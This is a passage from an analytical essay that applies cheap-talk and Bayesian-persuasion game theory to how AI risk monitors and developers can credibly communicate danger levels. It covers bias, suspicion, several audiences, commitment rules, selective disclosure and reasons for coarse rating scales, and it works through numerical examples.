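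3. A recommendation of reform 2 is right 75% of the time. The lawmaker is then indifferent between passing it and doing nothing, and passes it half the time. The think tank gets one point on average.

Both recommendations are worth one point to the think tank, so it has no reason to prefer either, and it does better than the zero points it would get by staying silent. Lipnowski and Ravid describe this as gaining credibility by "degrading self-serving information". The recommendation the think tank would most like to make has to be the less reliable one. This no longer works when there is only one reform to recommend, or when a campaign group has only one warning to give, and neither side can then do better than with no communication.

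A speaker can be indifferent to the truth and still be informative on a single scale if it benefits from moving its audience in either direction. Lipnowski and Ravid's example is a broker who earns a fee on every trade, whether the client buys or sells. In the equilibrium that is best for both, the broker tells the client whether the right holding is above or below the median. The AI counterpart might be a newsletter that gains readers whenever it changes their minds. It could credibly report that things are better or worse than its readers thought. With equally likely states, the cutoff is at 0.50, the reactions are 0.25 and 0.75, and the readers' loss is 0.0208. This is slightly less than the 0.0233 loss under the two-level scale of a monitor with a bias of 0.05, even though that monitor wants almost the same reactions as its audience.

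It is doubtful how far one can rely on such indifference. Steg, Garashli and colleagues (2023), in *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives*, made the speaker's wishes depend slightly on the state and let the audience know. With two possible states, some informative equilibria, including one that gives the speaker its best possible result, survive a range of such changes. In the think-tank example, every average payoff from zero to one point is possible in equilibrium, but only the two extremes survive. No informative equilibrium survives every small change.

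It is worse if the audience doesn't know about the change. Steg and colleagues cite an earlier finding that, in a related class of models with several dimensions, slight uncertainty about the speaker's wishes destroys every informative equilibrium. For example, if each newsletter has a small private preference for gloomy or cheerful headlines, it will print the kind it prefers regardless of what it knows.

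### An honest monitor under suspicion

Suspicion can do similar damage to an unbiased monitor. *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations* (Morgan and Stocken, 2003) models investors who read a stock analyst's report without knowing whether the analyst wants to inform them or raise the share price. In the model, any uncertainty about the analyst's incentives makes full disclosure impossible, and rating categories like those that brokerages use arise in equilibrium. Under certain conditions, an honest analyst can credibly convey bad news but never good news, because a dishonest analyst would want to give good news too.

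An audience that suspects a monitor of alarmism will believe its reports of calm but not its reports of grave danger, which reverses the roles of good and bad news.

Suppose the audience thinks the monitor is equally likely to be honest, with a bias of 0, or alarmist, with a bias of 0.3. Exact reports then fail, as before, because the audience would discount them and even the honest monitor would have to exaggerate to compensate.

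A two-level scale can survive this suspicion. One can find it as follows.

1. Each monitor chooses the label whose reaction is closer to what it wants. If the honest one switches from "low" to "high" at h, the alarmist switches at h − 0.3.
2. The audience averages over both. After "low" it reacts at [h² + (h − 0.3)²] ÷ [2(2h − 0.3)], and after "high" at [2 − h² − (h − 0.3)²] ÷ [2(2.3 − 2h)].
3. The honest monitor wants a reaction equal to the state, so h must be midway between the two reactions. This gives h ≈ 0.38.

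The alarmist's cutoff is therefore about 0.08, so the alarmist issues a high alert in more than nine out of ten states. When the honest monitor issues a high alert, the state is 0.69 on average. But about 60% of high alerts come from alarmists, and the state averages only 0.54 when they issue one, so the audience reacts to any high alert as if the state were 0.60. An honest high alert therefore gets a weaker reaction, on average, than the state warrants, and the honest monitor can't correct this with words alone.

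Suspicion also changes how the honest monitor behaves. If the audience trusted it, it could report every state exactly, and if it were limited to two levels, it would put the cutoff at 0.50. Under suspicion it calls a state of 0.40 "high", because the audience's reaction to "high", 0.60, is closer to the true state than its reaction to "low", 0.16. Someone who later learned the true state might take this for exaggeration and conclude that the suspicion was right.

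The audience can believe more than two levels here, but the extra detail is all at the calm end. In a finer equilibrium, the honest monitor reports every state below about 0.22 exactly. The audience believes these reports because an alarmist with a bias of 0.3 never wants a reaction that weak. States between 0.22 and 0.42 get a reaction of 0.22, which is too weak because alarmists use the same label in the calmest states. All states above 0.42 still fall into a single "high" level, with a reaction of 0.62. The audience's average loss falls from 0.049 to 0.043, but the audience is hardly better informed about serious states than it was with two levels. Morgan and Stocken found the same pattern, but in their case the extra detail was about bad company news.

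A smaller suspicion does less harm. If the audience thought there was only a 10% chance that the monitor was alarmist, the honest monitor's cutoff on a two-level scale would be 0.47, and the audience would respond to its high alerts with a reaction of 0.71 when the state averaged 0.74. Exact reports of serious states would still be impossible.

So even if Anthropic has no alarmist bias, an accusation like David Sacks's may have made its warnings less precise to anyone who found the accusation plausible. The model implies that the company's reassurances would lose less precision than its warnings. If a developer were suspected of playing down risks, its reassurances would lose more. A campaign group's good faith would not help it unless the audience could see that good faith.

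Suspicion can also restrain a dishonest speaker. *Truth and Deception* (2026), an accounting study, looks at companies for which misreporting is costly, so their reports are not pure cheap talk. It finds that when investors are less sure how much a company gains from a high share price, its report is harder to interpret, but the company exaggerates less on average. The market responds less to the report, so the company gains less by inflating it.

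### When nobody knows which way the monitor leans

An audience may suspect that a monitor is biased without knowing in which direction. AI developers could be an example, since they may have reasons both to calm the public and to frighten it.

Suppose the bias is equally likely to be 0.3 or −0.3, and the scale has two levels. By symmetry, the midpoint between the audience's two reactions is 0.50. The alarmist monitor says "high" when the state is above 0.20, and the reassuring monitor says it when the state is above 0.80. The audience reacts at 0.34 after "low" and at 0.66 after "high", and its loss is 0.058. If the audience knew which bias the monitor had, it would believe nothing, because both biases exceed the limit of 0.25 in size, and its loss would be 0.083. The monitor also benefits from the audience's uncertainty, since its loss is 0.090 with the two-level scale and 0.173 under babbling.

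The audience learns more from the monitor's messages when it doesn't know which way the monitor is biased. When it hears "high", it can't rule out that the message comes from a reassuring monitor, which would say "high" only if the risk were grave. This makes an alarmist monitor's "high" more credible than it would be if the audience knew its bias, and the same applies to a reassuring monitor's "low".

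The effect is more pronounced with smaller biases. Suppose the bias of 0.05 in the worked case is equally likely to go in either direction, and the monitor reports the reaction it wants. A report of 0.65 comes either from an alarmist that saw 0.60 or from a reassuring monitor that saw 0.70. Those two states average 0.65, so the audience takes the report at face value, and each monitor gets the reaction it wanted. Reports need to be vague only at the ends of the scale, where the reassuring monitor reports 0.05 for every state below 0.10 and the alarmist reports 0.95 for every state above 0.90. The audience's loss is 0.0023, about a seventh of its loss when it knows the direction of the bias.

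This works perfectly only if the odds are even. If the audience thinks the monitor is three times as likely to be alarmist as reassuring, the average state behind a report of 0.65 is 0.625. The audience then has to subtract 0.025, and exact reports again can't be believed. When all states are equally likely, the levels away from the ends of the scale widen just as they would for a monitor with a known bias of 0.025, which is the average of the biases the audience thinks possible. A designer who wants to use the level formula should therefore start with that average. The spread around the average separately makes reports less useful, because the audience can't tell whether a given report is too high or too low.

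The following table compares the audience's loss when it knows only the odds with its average loss when the monitor must disclose its bias. The figures for a hidden bias use the finest scales described above. For biases of −0.3 and 0.3, the finest scale is continuous, like the one for 0.05, and does slightly better than two levels.

| Equally likely biases | Loss if the bias is hidden | Loss if the bias is disclosed |
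|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.3 | 0.043 | 0.042 |
| −0.3 and 0.3 | 0.054 | 0.083 |
| −0.05 and 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.016 |

Disclosure hurts the audience when the possible biases have opposite signs. When the monitor is either honest or alarmist, disclosure helps slightly on average, because two large and opposite effects nearly cancel. The audience's loss falls from 0.023 to zero if the monitor is honest, and rises from 0.063 to 0.083 if it is alarmist, because the audience then ignores its announcements.

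*When mandatory disclosure hurts* (Li and Madarasz, 2008) compares requiring an expert to disclose their bias to a decision maker with letting them hide it. In many situations, both the expert and the decision maker are better off without mandatory disclosure. Hiding the bias lets the more biased type of expert communicate more precisely, and when the types lean in different directions, the less biased type may communicate more precisely too. In some cases, experts could voluntarily reveal their bias in equilibrium and still communicate, but mandatory disclosure would prevent any meaningful communication.

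Checkable evidence does not remove the problem. *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022) describes an expert who may have no information to disclose. If the decision maker knows that the expert is biased upwards, they suspect that silence is hiding a low state, and so react too weakly when the expert really did know nothing. An AI evaluator known to favour strong regulation might face the same suspicion if it published no results on a new model, even if it had not tested the model.

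All of these results assume that people discount biased advice correctly. *The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments in which people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less. But they could also feel more pressure to follow it, because they felt obliged to satisfy the adviser's personal interests. This seems most relevant to an official who deals with a developer in person. A member of the public who reads an alert online has little reason to feel that obligation.

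For a hidden direction of bias to help, each listener must also be unsure of it. If half the public is certain that a developer is scaremongering and the other half is certain that it is covering up risks, each half thinks it knows the bias, so neither has much reason to believe what the developer says.

### One announcement for several audiences

A public alert reaches legislators, investors, rival companies and campaigners at once, and they don't all want the same reaction, so the monitor has a different bias relative to each of them, even if its own wishes never change.

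*How to Talk to Multiple Audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2008) extends Crawford and Sobel's model to two audiences. Each audience cares only about its own reaction, while the monitor cares about both. If the monitor speaks to each audience privately, it can tell each just as much as if the other did not exist. If it has to make one public announcement and cares equally about both reactions, it behaves as if it were addressing a single audience, with a bias equal to the average of its biases towards the two.

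The reason is easiest to see with squared losses. Suppose the monitor wants 0.3 more reaction than the AI industry would choose and 0.3 less than campaigners would choose. In private it could tell neither of them anything, as both biases are above 0.25 in size. Now suppose it announces the state publicly, both audiences believe it, and it considers exaggerating by an amount d. The industry's reaction would move closer to what the monitor wants and the campaigners' would move further away. Its total loss would be

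(0.3 − d)² + (0.3 + d)² = 0.18 + 2d².

This is smallest when d is zero, so the monitor tells the exact truth. Goltsman and Pavlov let reactions run past the ends of the scale, which keeps the result exact even in extreme states. In 1989, Farrell and Gibbons found a similar effect, which they called mutual discipline, in a simpler model with two states and two possible reactions for each audience.

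A second audience can also destroy credibility. Suppose the monitor's bias is 0.05 towards the government and 0.6 towards the general public. It could give the government a private briefing with three levels. But the average bias is 0.325, so the government would learn nothing from a public announcement, because it would suspect that the monitor had chosen its words for the public. Farrell and Gibbons called this subversion.

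They called the intermediate case one-sided discipline. If the monitor's bias towards the public is 0.3 instead of 0.6, the average bias is 0.175, and a public announcement can have two levels with a cutoff at 0.15. The public learns something it would not have believed in private, and the government learns less than it would have in a briefing. The monitor may prefer either arrangement. Goltsman and Pavlov consider a monitor that agrees completely with one audience and disagrees with the other by between 0.25 and 0.5. It does better in public when the disagreement is below about 0.29, and better in private when it is above that.

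Smith's slides describe a business case, from a 1994 paper by Gigler, that may be closer to an AI developer's situation. A company that needs to raise money knows how strong demand for its product is. It wants investors to think demand is strong, so that it can sell its shares at a high price, and its competitor to think demand is weak, so that the competitor produces less. Neither would believe what the company told them privately. A public claim of strong demand lets the company raise money more cheaply but also makes the competitor more aggressive. Companies with stronger demand are more willing to accept this tradeoff, so a public statement can be informative. It can convey only broad levels of demand, and it works if the company needs to raise a moderate amount.

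An AI developer may face a similar trade-off when it announces that a model has dangerous capabilities. Investors may take the news as a sign of a powerful product, and regulators as a reason for stricter rules. If so, the developer would be tempted to exaggerate the capabilities when speaking privately to investors and to play them down when speaking privately to regulators. A public announcement would be more believable than either private statement, especially if the two temptations were about equally strong. If the developer cared far more about its share price than about regulation, Goltsman and Pavlov's average would be weighted heavily towards investors, and the public announcement would be hardly more credible than a private statement to them.

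A monitor can sometimes do better still by combining public and private messages. In one of Goltsman and Pavlov's examples, reversed to fit an alarmist, the monitor agrees completely with the government and wants 0.25 more reaction than the industry does. It first announces publicly whether the state is above or below 0.268, then tells the government the exact figure in private only if the state is below. The monitor's total loss is 0.129, compared with 0.135 for the best purely public announcement and 0.146 for purely private ones.

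The government might also want the exact figure in serious states, and at that point the monitor would have no reason to mislead it. But promising that briefing would change the monitor's public alerts. If a "high" alert also brought the government exact information, the monitor would find "high" more attractive near the cutoff and would start using it in calmer states, so the industry would discount the alert further. When the same body publishes alerts and briefs ministers, its private briefings therefore affect how much the public can believe, even if no outsider learns what was said in them.

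## Comparing with a monitor that can bind itself in advance

A monitor's scale is coarse because of its audience's suspicion if the same monitor would use a finer scale when it could bind itself in advance. Checking this requires a second calculation with the same bias and audience, but with a monitor that can commit. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out the theory of this benchmark in *Bayesian Persuasion*.

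Their leading example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and 30% of defendants are guilty. If the prosecutor could say anything he liked, the judge would ignore him and always acquit. Suppose instead that he decides in advance how to investigate, and the law makes him report the full result. Out of 100 defendants, the investigation that serves him best points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows this, but each defendant it points to is as likely to be guilty as innocent, so she convicts all 60.

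Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication, including cheap talk, can leave the sender better off than a binding rule of its own choice. The difference between the sender's payoff under that rule and its payoff under cheap talk is therefore what it loses by being unable to commit. A binding rule also fixes what each message means, which rules out babbling and removes the question of which equilibrium to expect.

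Full commitment is a strong assumption, but some institutions come close to it. American law obliges prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the accused. Medical researchers have to register a clinical trial before enrolling patients, and leading journals won't consider the results otherwise. An AI monitor would be in a similar position if it had to publish its tests and cutoffs before running the tests, and outsiders could see whether it kept to them.

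### When the reaction can take any strength

In the worked case, the monitor's loss is always b² higher than the audience's. To see why, let a be the audience's reaction to a message. The monitor's loss in state θ is

(a − θ − b)² = (a − θ)² − 2b(a − θ) + b².

Because a is the average of the states behind the message, a − θ averages to zero over those states. The middle term drops out, which leaves the audience's loss plus b². This holds for any reporting rule, vague or exact, as long as the audience understands it. Since the rule doesn't affect b², the best rule for both the monitor and the audience is to report the exact state. With a bias of 0.05, commitment reduces the monitor's loss from 0.0184 to 0.0025 and the audience's from 0.0159 to zero.

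An alarmist monitor would promise to tell the exact truth because the average reaction is 0.50 under every rule, so vagueness cannot raise it and only makes reactions too strong in some states and too weak in others. Kamenica and Gentzkow compare this kind of disagreement to a sunk cost, which should not affect the choice of a rule. The disagreement does tempt the monitor to exaggerate once it knows the state, which would reduce its loss by 0.0025 if the audience were fooled. But because the audience guards against exaggeration, the monitor loses 0.0159 on average, over six times as much.

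With a larger constant bias of 0.25, which is too large for cheap talk to work, the monitor would also bind itself to exact reports, and its loss would fall from 0.1458 to 0.0625. Here the monitor is forced to use the coarse scale, which hurts it as much as it hurts the audience.

The answer can change if the bias varies with the state. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider a lobbyist whose favourite policy is a weighted average of the socially best policy and a fixed, more extreme one. The lobbyist would commission a study that reveals everything if the weight on the socially best policy is above one half, and no study if it is below.

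The same algebra covers monitors whose bias is not constant. The institute that wants 1.125 times its legislators' reaction would choose exact reports, which would cut its loss from 0.0201 to 0.0052. An agency that is very afraid of panic might want every reaction pulled 60% of the way back towards 0.50. It would bind itself to say nothing, because its loss is 0.0133 with silence and 0.0300 with exact reports.

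A scale with a few broad levels is never the single best choice for these monitors. If one of them uses such a scale, it either cannot commit in advance or has a reason that the model leaves out, such as short scales being easier to remember.

### When the audience can only act or not act

Suppose a government can either pause development of an AI system or let it continue. It pauses only if the expected value of the state θ is at least 0.70. Without information, it expects 0.50 and does not pause. A monitor with bias b wants a pause whenever θ + b is at least 0.70, so it would like to issue an alert whenever θ is at least 0.70 − b.

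With a bias of 0.20, the monitor issues an alert in every state above 0.50. The states that trigger an alert average 0.75, so the government believes the alert and pauses. The monitor gets a pause in exactly the states where it wants one, so no binding rule could improve its outcome. A third level would not help it, because the government has only two actions.

With a bias of 0.35, the monitor would issue an alert in every state above 0.35. The average state behind an alert would be only 0.675, so the government ignores alerts and never pauses. The monitor would give up its alerts in the mildest of these states if that made the government act on the rest. But in a state of 0.38, for example, it would still prefer a pause and so would issue an alert, and the government knows this.

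Commitment solves this problem. The monitor binds itself to issue alerts only when the state is above 0.40, which raises the average state during an alert to exactly 0.70, and the government pauses. The government is indifferent about pausing at that average, but Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent receiver does what the sender wants. This assumption matters little, because a cutoff of 0.41 would raise the average to 0.705 and give the government a clear reason to pause.

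| Bias | Monitor wants a pause above | Average state behind such an alert | Cutoff without commitment | Cutoff with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.800 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.750 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.700 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.675 | none believed | 0.40 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.500 | none believed | 0.40 |

The scale has two levels in every row where it works. Whether the government believes a strongly biased monitor's alerts depends on whether the monitor can commit in advance, but commitment never adds a level. A campaign group that wants a pause in every state would bind itself to the same cutoff as the monitor with a bias of 0.35, because in both cases the cutoff depends only on how much evidence the government requires.

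In Smith's version of the yes-or-no problem, the audience acts as soon as the expected state exceeds 0.50. The average state above any cutoff is higher than that, so the audience believes every alarmist except one that wants action regardless of the state. Smith also points out that a biased sender can shift its audience's average behaviour here, but not when the audience can react with any strength. A fully informed government would pause in 30% of states, but the monitor with a bias of 0.20 gets it to pause in 50%.

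Commitment can also benefit the monitor without benefiting the government. Suppose a pause in state θ is worth θ − 0.70 to the government and θ + b − 0.70 to the monitor, where b is the monitor's bias, and no pause is worth zero to both. Commitment raises the average payoff of the monitor with a bias of 0.35 from zero to 0.21. The government gains nothing, because the harm from unnecessary pauses cancels the benefit of the necessary ones. The government would gain 0.045 from exact information, and it gains 0.025 from the monitor with a bias of 0.20, which cannot commit.

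Kamenica and Gentzkow find the same pattern for a seller who decides how much a customer can learn from a free trial. The seller's best trial makes the remaining buyers just willing to buy, and the seller keeps the whole benefit. So a government should ask who chose the cutoff in a binding alert rule, and not assume the rule serves its interests merely because the monitor obeys it.

### How finely the audience can react

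Whether commitment would make a scale finer depends on how many different reactions the audience has. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a committed sender never needs more messages than the receiver has actions, because it can replace each message with a recommendation to take the action that message would have led to. OpenAI says it has two levels because each carries a definite duty, which fits this result.

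Real audiences often fall between the two extremes. Suppose the audience in the worked case could react only at nine evenly spaced strengths, from 1/18 to 17/18. The monitor, with its bias of 0.05, names the strength closest to the one it wants. The audience would prefer a slightly weaker reaction, but the next strength down is too weak to be an improvement, so it follows the recommendation.

All nine levels are believable without commitment, and the audience's loss is about 0.0033, a fifth of what it was with three levels. Commitment wouldn't help the monitor either, because in every state it already gets the available reaction it most prefers.

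As with dangers that come in distinct steps, the bias must be less than half a step, which is 0.056 here. The audience must also be unable to choose any reaction in between. If it could, it would lower most of its reactions by 0.05, and the levels would unravel as exact reports did. A legislature with only a few legal measures available might meet this condition, but investors would not, because they can sell any number of shares.

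Kamenica and Lin (2024), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, measured how often commitment has no value when there are finitely many states and actions. They gave equal weight to every possible combination of the two sides' preferences. With many states, commitment has no value in about 1 in 4 combinations when there are two actions, 1 in 27 when there are three, and 1 in 256 when there are four. Many of these combinations would never occur with a real monitor and audience, so the exact shares mean little for AI. But as in the worked cases, commitment is more likely to matter when the audience has more ways to react.

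Kamenica and Lin also prove that in almost all such finite settings, commitment is valuable exactly when the best binding rule randomizes, as the prosecutor's does. Committing to the cutoff of 0.40 is valuable without any randomizing, but only because the state can take any value, which lets the monitor place the cutoff exactly where the average state above it is 0.70.

Suppose instead that the monitor can distinguish only ten equally likely states, 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, and that the government requires an average of 0.72. Without commitment, a monitor with a bias of 0.35 would issue alerts in the top six states. Those states average 0.70, so the government would ignore the alerts. With commitment, the same monitor would always issue an alert in the top five states and would issue one five times out of nine in the sixth, at 0.45.

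Two equally dangerous AI systems could then get different ratings even if the monitor followed its rule perfectly. Kamenica and Lin describe such grades as unfair in their example of a school that rates its students for employers. The rule would also be hard to enforce, because no single alert at 0.45 could show that the monitor had broken it.

### A rule that binds only some of the time

Most institutions are only partly bound by the reporting rules they announce. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022) assume that a sender announces an official reporting rule, which the institution follows with a known probability. Otherwise, the sender sees the state and chooses any message it likes. The receiver sees the message but not whether the rule produced it. The sender cares only about the receiver's action, and there are finitely many states and actions.

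A campaign group that wants a pause in every state is a sender of this type. Its research staff follow the official rule if they are independent, but if its leadership interferes, the group always issues an alert. The government will believe the alerts only if the official cutoff is high enough to make up for the false ones.

1. Let r be the probability that the staff follow the rule, and t the official cutoff. An official alert occurs with probability r(1 − t), and the average state behind it is (1 + t)/2.
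2. An alert due to interference occurs with probability 1 − r, and the average state behind it is 0.50, which is 0.20 below what the government requires.
3. The official alerts must exceed the requirement by enough to cover this shortfall, so r(1 − t)(t − 0.40)/2 must be at least 0.20(1 − r).
4. The group chooses the lowest t that satisfies this condition, because a lower cutoff brings more pauses.

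| Probability that the rule is followed | Official cutoff | How often the government pauses |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 0.95 | 0.44 | 58% |
| 0.90 | 0.49 | 56% |
| 0.82 | 0.65 | 46% |
| 0.80 | none works | never |

A small chance of interference does little damage, but if the probability of no interference falls below about 0.816, no cutoff works and the government never pauses. Just above that point, it still pauses 43% of the time. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that if commitment is ever valuable to the sender, such a collapse of trust occurs for some prior beliefs and some level of reliability. They also prove that it rarely occurs near full reliability, so conclusions about a fully bound sender usually still hold when there is a slight chance of interference.

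Their second result is that the receiver can benefit when the institution becomes less reliable. For example, a head of state wants a firm to invest in a country whose economy is equally likely to be good or bad, and asks the central bank for a report. The firm makes a large investment, worth 2 to the leader, if the economy is at least 75% likely to be good. It makes none if that probability is below 25%, and otherwise makes a small one, worth 1.

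If the bank is completely reliable, the leader commissions a report that is right only three times in four. The firm then makes a large investment half the time and a small one otherwise, and its average profit is 1/4, the same as without a report. If the bank resists interference only two times in three, such a report no longer persuades the firm to make a large investment. The leader has to commission a fully accurate one, and the firm's average profit rises to 1/3. If the bank is any less reliable, even a fully accurate report doesn't persuade the firm, and the leader can do no better than reveal nothing.

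An alarmist monitor that loses some trust might likewise have to promise to publish reassuring findings that it would otherwise have blurred. This cannot help the government in the pause example, because the average state behind an alert is exactly 0.70 at every level of reliability that works. The central bank's client gains because it has a middle option, and the reliable bank's report left out information relevant to that choice.

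How often a monitor must follow its rule also depends on its bias. The monitor with a bias of 0.35 would interfere only in states above 0.35, so its false alerts do much less damage than the campaign group's. By the same calculation, it needs to follow its rule only about 27% of the time for some cutoff to work.

*Bayesian persuasion under partial commitment* (Min, 2021) shows that, however large the bias, both the monitor and the audience can do better under partial commitment than under cheap talk, and better still under full commitment. This result applies when reactions can take any strength, states are equally likely and losses are squared.

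The earlier example of a monitor that is equally likely to be honest or to have a bias of 0.3 can also describe a single monitor with a bias of 0.3 that has promised to report as the honest one would, and keeps the promise half the time. Compared with no commitment, the promise roughly halves the audience's loss and reduces the monitor's loss from 0.173 to 0.133.

### A rule that the audience can check only by counting

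*Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) instead assumes that the audience cannot see how a sender chooses its messages but can see how often the sender uses each one, as anyone can look up a university's distribution of grades. The sender can then break its own rule undetected only if it leaves these frequencies unchanged.

They compare a used-car dealer with a school. In both examples, 30% of the cars or students are good, and the buyer or employer wants one that is at least 50% likely to be good. The best binding rule for both the dealer and the school is the same as the prosecutor's, which is to pass all the good ones and three sevenths of the bad ones, so 60% pass.

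The dealer earns the same from any sale but would rather keep a good car than a bad one, so it can fail the good cars and pass the same number of bad ones without changing the 60% pass rate. Buyers foresee this and buy nothing. The school gains more from placing a good student than a bad one. It would lose from such a swap, so employers can trust its grades.

A rule is credible in this sense if the sender could not gain by reshuffling messages among states while keeping each message's frequency the same. Lin and Liu show that if the sender's benefit from a stronger reaction grows with the state, any rule under which higher states never lead to weaker reactions is credible.

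The monitors in both worked cases resemble the school. Suppose the monitor with a bias of 0.05 reports on two AI systems, one at 0.60 and one at 0.65. If it tells the truth, it loses 0.0025 on each system, or 0.005 in total. To exaggerate the first without changing the frequencies, it has to swap the two reports. Its loss on the first system then falls to zero, but its loss on the second rises to 0.01, because it wants a reaction of 0.70 and gets 0.60. Swapping raises its total loss to 0.01, so it prefers to tell the truth, and exact reports become believable.

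The same applies to the monitor with a bias of 0.35 that has promised to issue alerts only above 0.40. If it issues one of its alerts at a state of 0.38, it must withhold another in a more serious state, where it wants a pause more. Lin and Liu prove that when the audience has only two actions and both sides benefit more from acting as the state rises, the sender loses nothing from this weaker form of commitment.

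An AI developer could be more like the car dealer. If its most dangerous models were also its most profitable, it would lose more money from a pause when the public needed one more. A developer that had to issue alerts about a fixed share of its models would then prefer to issue them about the harmless ones, so checking that it met its quota would not make the alerts credible.

Counting also requires many announcements and a stable background rate of danger. Lin and Liu assume a very large population of cases whose true distribution the audience knows, and show that a large finite sample approximates this case. AI monitors issue few alerts, and nobody knows what share of future systems will be dangerous. If a monitor used its highest level more often each year, the audience could not tell from the count whether the monitor was exaggerating or the systems were becoming more dangerous.

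Repeated dealings can give a sender the same limited commitment without a formal quota. *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* (2026) shows that a long series of announcements can produce any result available in the counting model, even if the sender never sees how the receiver reacted. The need for a long series is again a problem for rare alerts.

### A promised test and secret ones

A monitor may keep its promise to run one test and publish the result, but then run others in private and publish only those results that suit it. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) analyses this possibility for a sender that cares only about the receiver's action. The receiver can verify any result the sender discloses, but doesn't see the tests the sender leaves out.

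The secret tests do no harm if the receiver knows how many the sender can run, because the sender can use its whole capacity on pointless tests and publish them all, proving that it is hiding nothing. If the receiver is unsure of the number, the outcome depends on whether the sender could ever gain by proving more after the promised test.

The campaign group with a cutoff of 0.40 has nothing to gain from running another test in secret. An alert already brings a pause, and when there is no alert, the state is below 0.40, so no genuine evidence could justify one. But if the government could also impose restrictions short of a pause, and the promised test led to those, the group would want to run a secret test and publish it only if it justified a pause. If the group published nothing, the government would suspect that a secret test had been reassuring, and might not impose even the restrictions.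 Dai and colleagues prove that with enough uncertainty about the sender's capacity, a sender in this position cannot do as well as one with full commitment.

Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, are more hopeful. They find that in a similar model, under general conditions, the sender can do as well as with full commitment. Dai and colleagues attribute the difference to Arieli and Stewart's placing no limits on what the receiver may believe after an unexpected disclosure. Dai and colleagues require the receiver to assign zero probability to any state the disclosed evidence rules out. This assumption seems safer for a government that reads the published tests.

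## Telling a forced scale from a chosen one

To work out what a monitor would do if it could bind itself, outsiders would need to know its bias, which they can only guess. But they can see how the monitor uses its scale and how people react to it. Six tests based on these observations help show whether suspicion is limiting the scale, though each can mislead.

### Coarse wording and coarse meaning

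Counting the labels on a scale does little to show whether it was forced, because the theory predicts coarse meaning but allows precise wording. Suppose the monitor in the worked case publishes a score out of 100. Whenever the state is between 0.133 and 0.467, it picks a number from 14 to 46 at random. A score of 20 then means the same as a score of 45, and the audience reacts to both in the same way, with an action of 0.300. If the monitor does the same in its other two ranges, the audience learns exactly what it would from "low", "middle" and "high". Crawford and Sobel describe the sender as adding noise in this way. *Non-Uniqueness of Equilibria in One-Shot Games of Strategic Communication* confirms that different rules for choosing messages can produce the same reactions.

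Coarse wording can also convey fine distinctions. A monitor with only two labels might announce "High" in a short note when the state is 0.55 and at a press conference when it is 0.90. If the audience has learned the difference, the scale has at least three levels. It is therefore better to count the different reactions to a monitor's announcements than to count its labels.

### Why a monitor might choose a coarse scale

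The simplest reason to use a coarse scale is that the audience has few possible responses, as in the yes-or-no case. Several other reasons also have nothing to do with suspicion.

Measurement error justifies some coarseness, but perhaps less than one would expect. If a monitor's estimate can be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, with all errors equally likely, the error alone causes a loss of about 0.0033. Rounding the estimate to five equal levels adds about the same amount, while rounding it to three adds 0.0093. An unbiased monitor with this much error could use five levels with little added loss, but using three would discard much of the information in its estimate.

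A monitor may also be vague because its audience misjudges how accurate it is. Gáti and Handlan (2025), in *Reputation for Confidence*, model a central bank that does not want to mislead the public. The public doesn't know how accurate the bank's forecasts are. If the public overestimates their accuracy, it will react too strongly to an exact figure, so the bank gives a range instead. In the model, the bank can reveal exactly what it has observed only if the public is right about its accuracy.

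People may find short scales easier to use, though there is some evidence against this. In 2005 a US law directed the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, to consider replacing the exact figures on its appliance energy labels with stars. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) reports that the commission ran its own tests and concluded that consumers learned most from exact energy costs.

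Some scales are coarse because laws or contracts refer to their levels. But this cannot explain why the first letter ratings of railroad bonds, which John Moody published in 1909, were coarse. *The Value of Ratings* notes that these ratings had no regulatory implications, yet a bond's yield rose when Moody rated it lower than its market price implied.

A monitor might also report only broad levels to keep exact results secret. Those results might help someone misuse an AI system, or the company that owns the system might insist on confidentiality. Harbaugh and Rasmusen point out that product certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratories typically keep exact test results confidential and publish only a pass.

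Schools often hide information that employers would readily believe. MIT's internal transcripts distinguished a B+ from a B−, but the official ones showed only full letter grades. Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2010), in *Information Disclosure and Unraveling in Matching Markets*, explain such practices as a way to improve students' average job placement. In one of their examples, half of all schools have students whose abilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the other half have students whose abilities are spread evenly from 0 to 50. Jobs are spread evenly from 0 to 100 in desirability. If every school reveals everything, students at the better schools get jobs worth 62.5 on average. If one of the better schools hides all its grades, employers treat each of its students as having an ability of 50. Three quarters of all students are below that, so each student at this school gets a job worth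 75.

Coarse grades can also make people work harder. Dubey and Geanakoplos (2010), in *Grading exams*, find that broad grades such as A, B and C often motivate students best when the students care mainly about their rank in class. An organisation that compares AI companies' safety practices might use broad grades for the same reason.

An outside evaluator may need to report in broad levels to get companies to take part. Harbaugh and Rasmusen's model of product certification can be applied to AI developers whose safety is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each developer wants the public to think it safe, and going through the evaluation is as bad for it as losing 0.2 in perceived safety.

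- If the evaluator publishes exact grades, only developers above 0.40 apply. A developer at 0.30 would be left with 0.10 after the cost. If it stays away, the public assumes it is an average non-applicant, at 0.20.
- If the evaluator publishes exact grades only above 0.40 and gives everyone between 0.20 and 0.40 the same "pass", all developers above 0.20 are willing to apply. The public's loss falls from 0.0053 to 0.0013.

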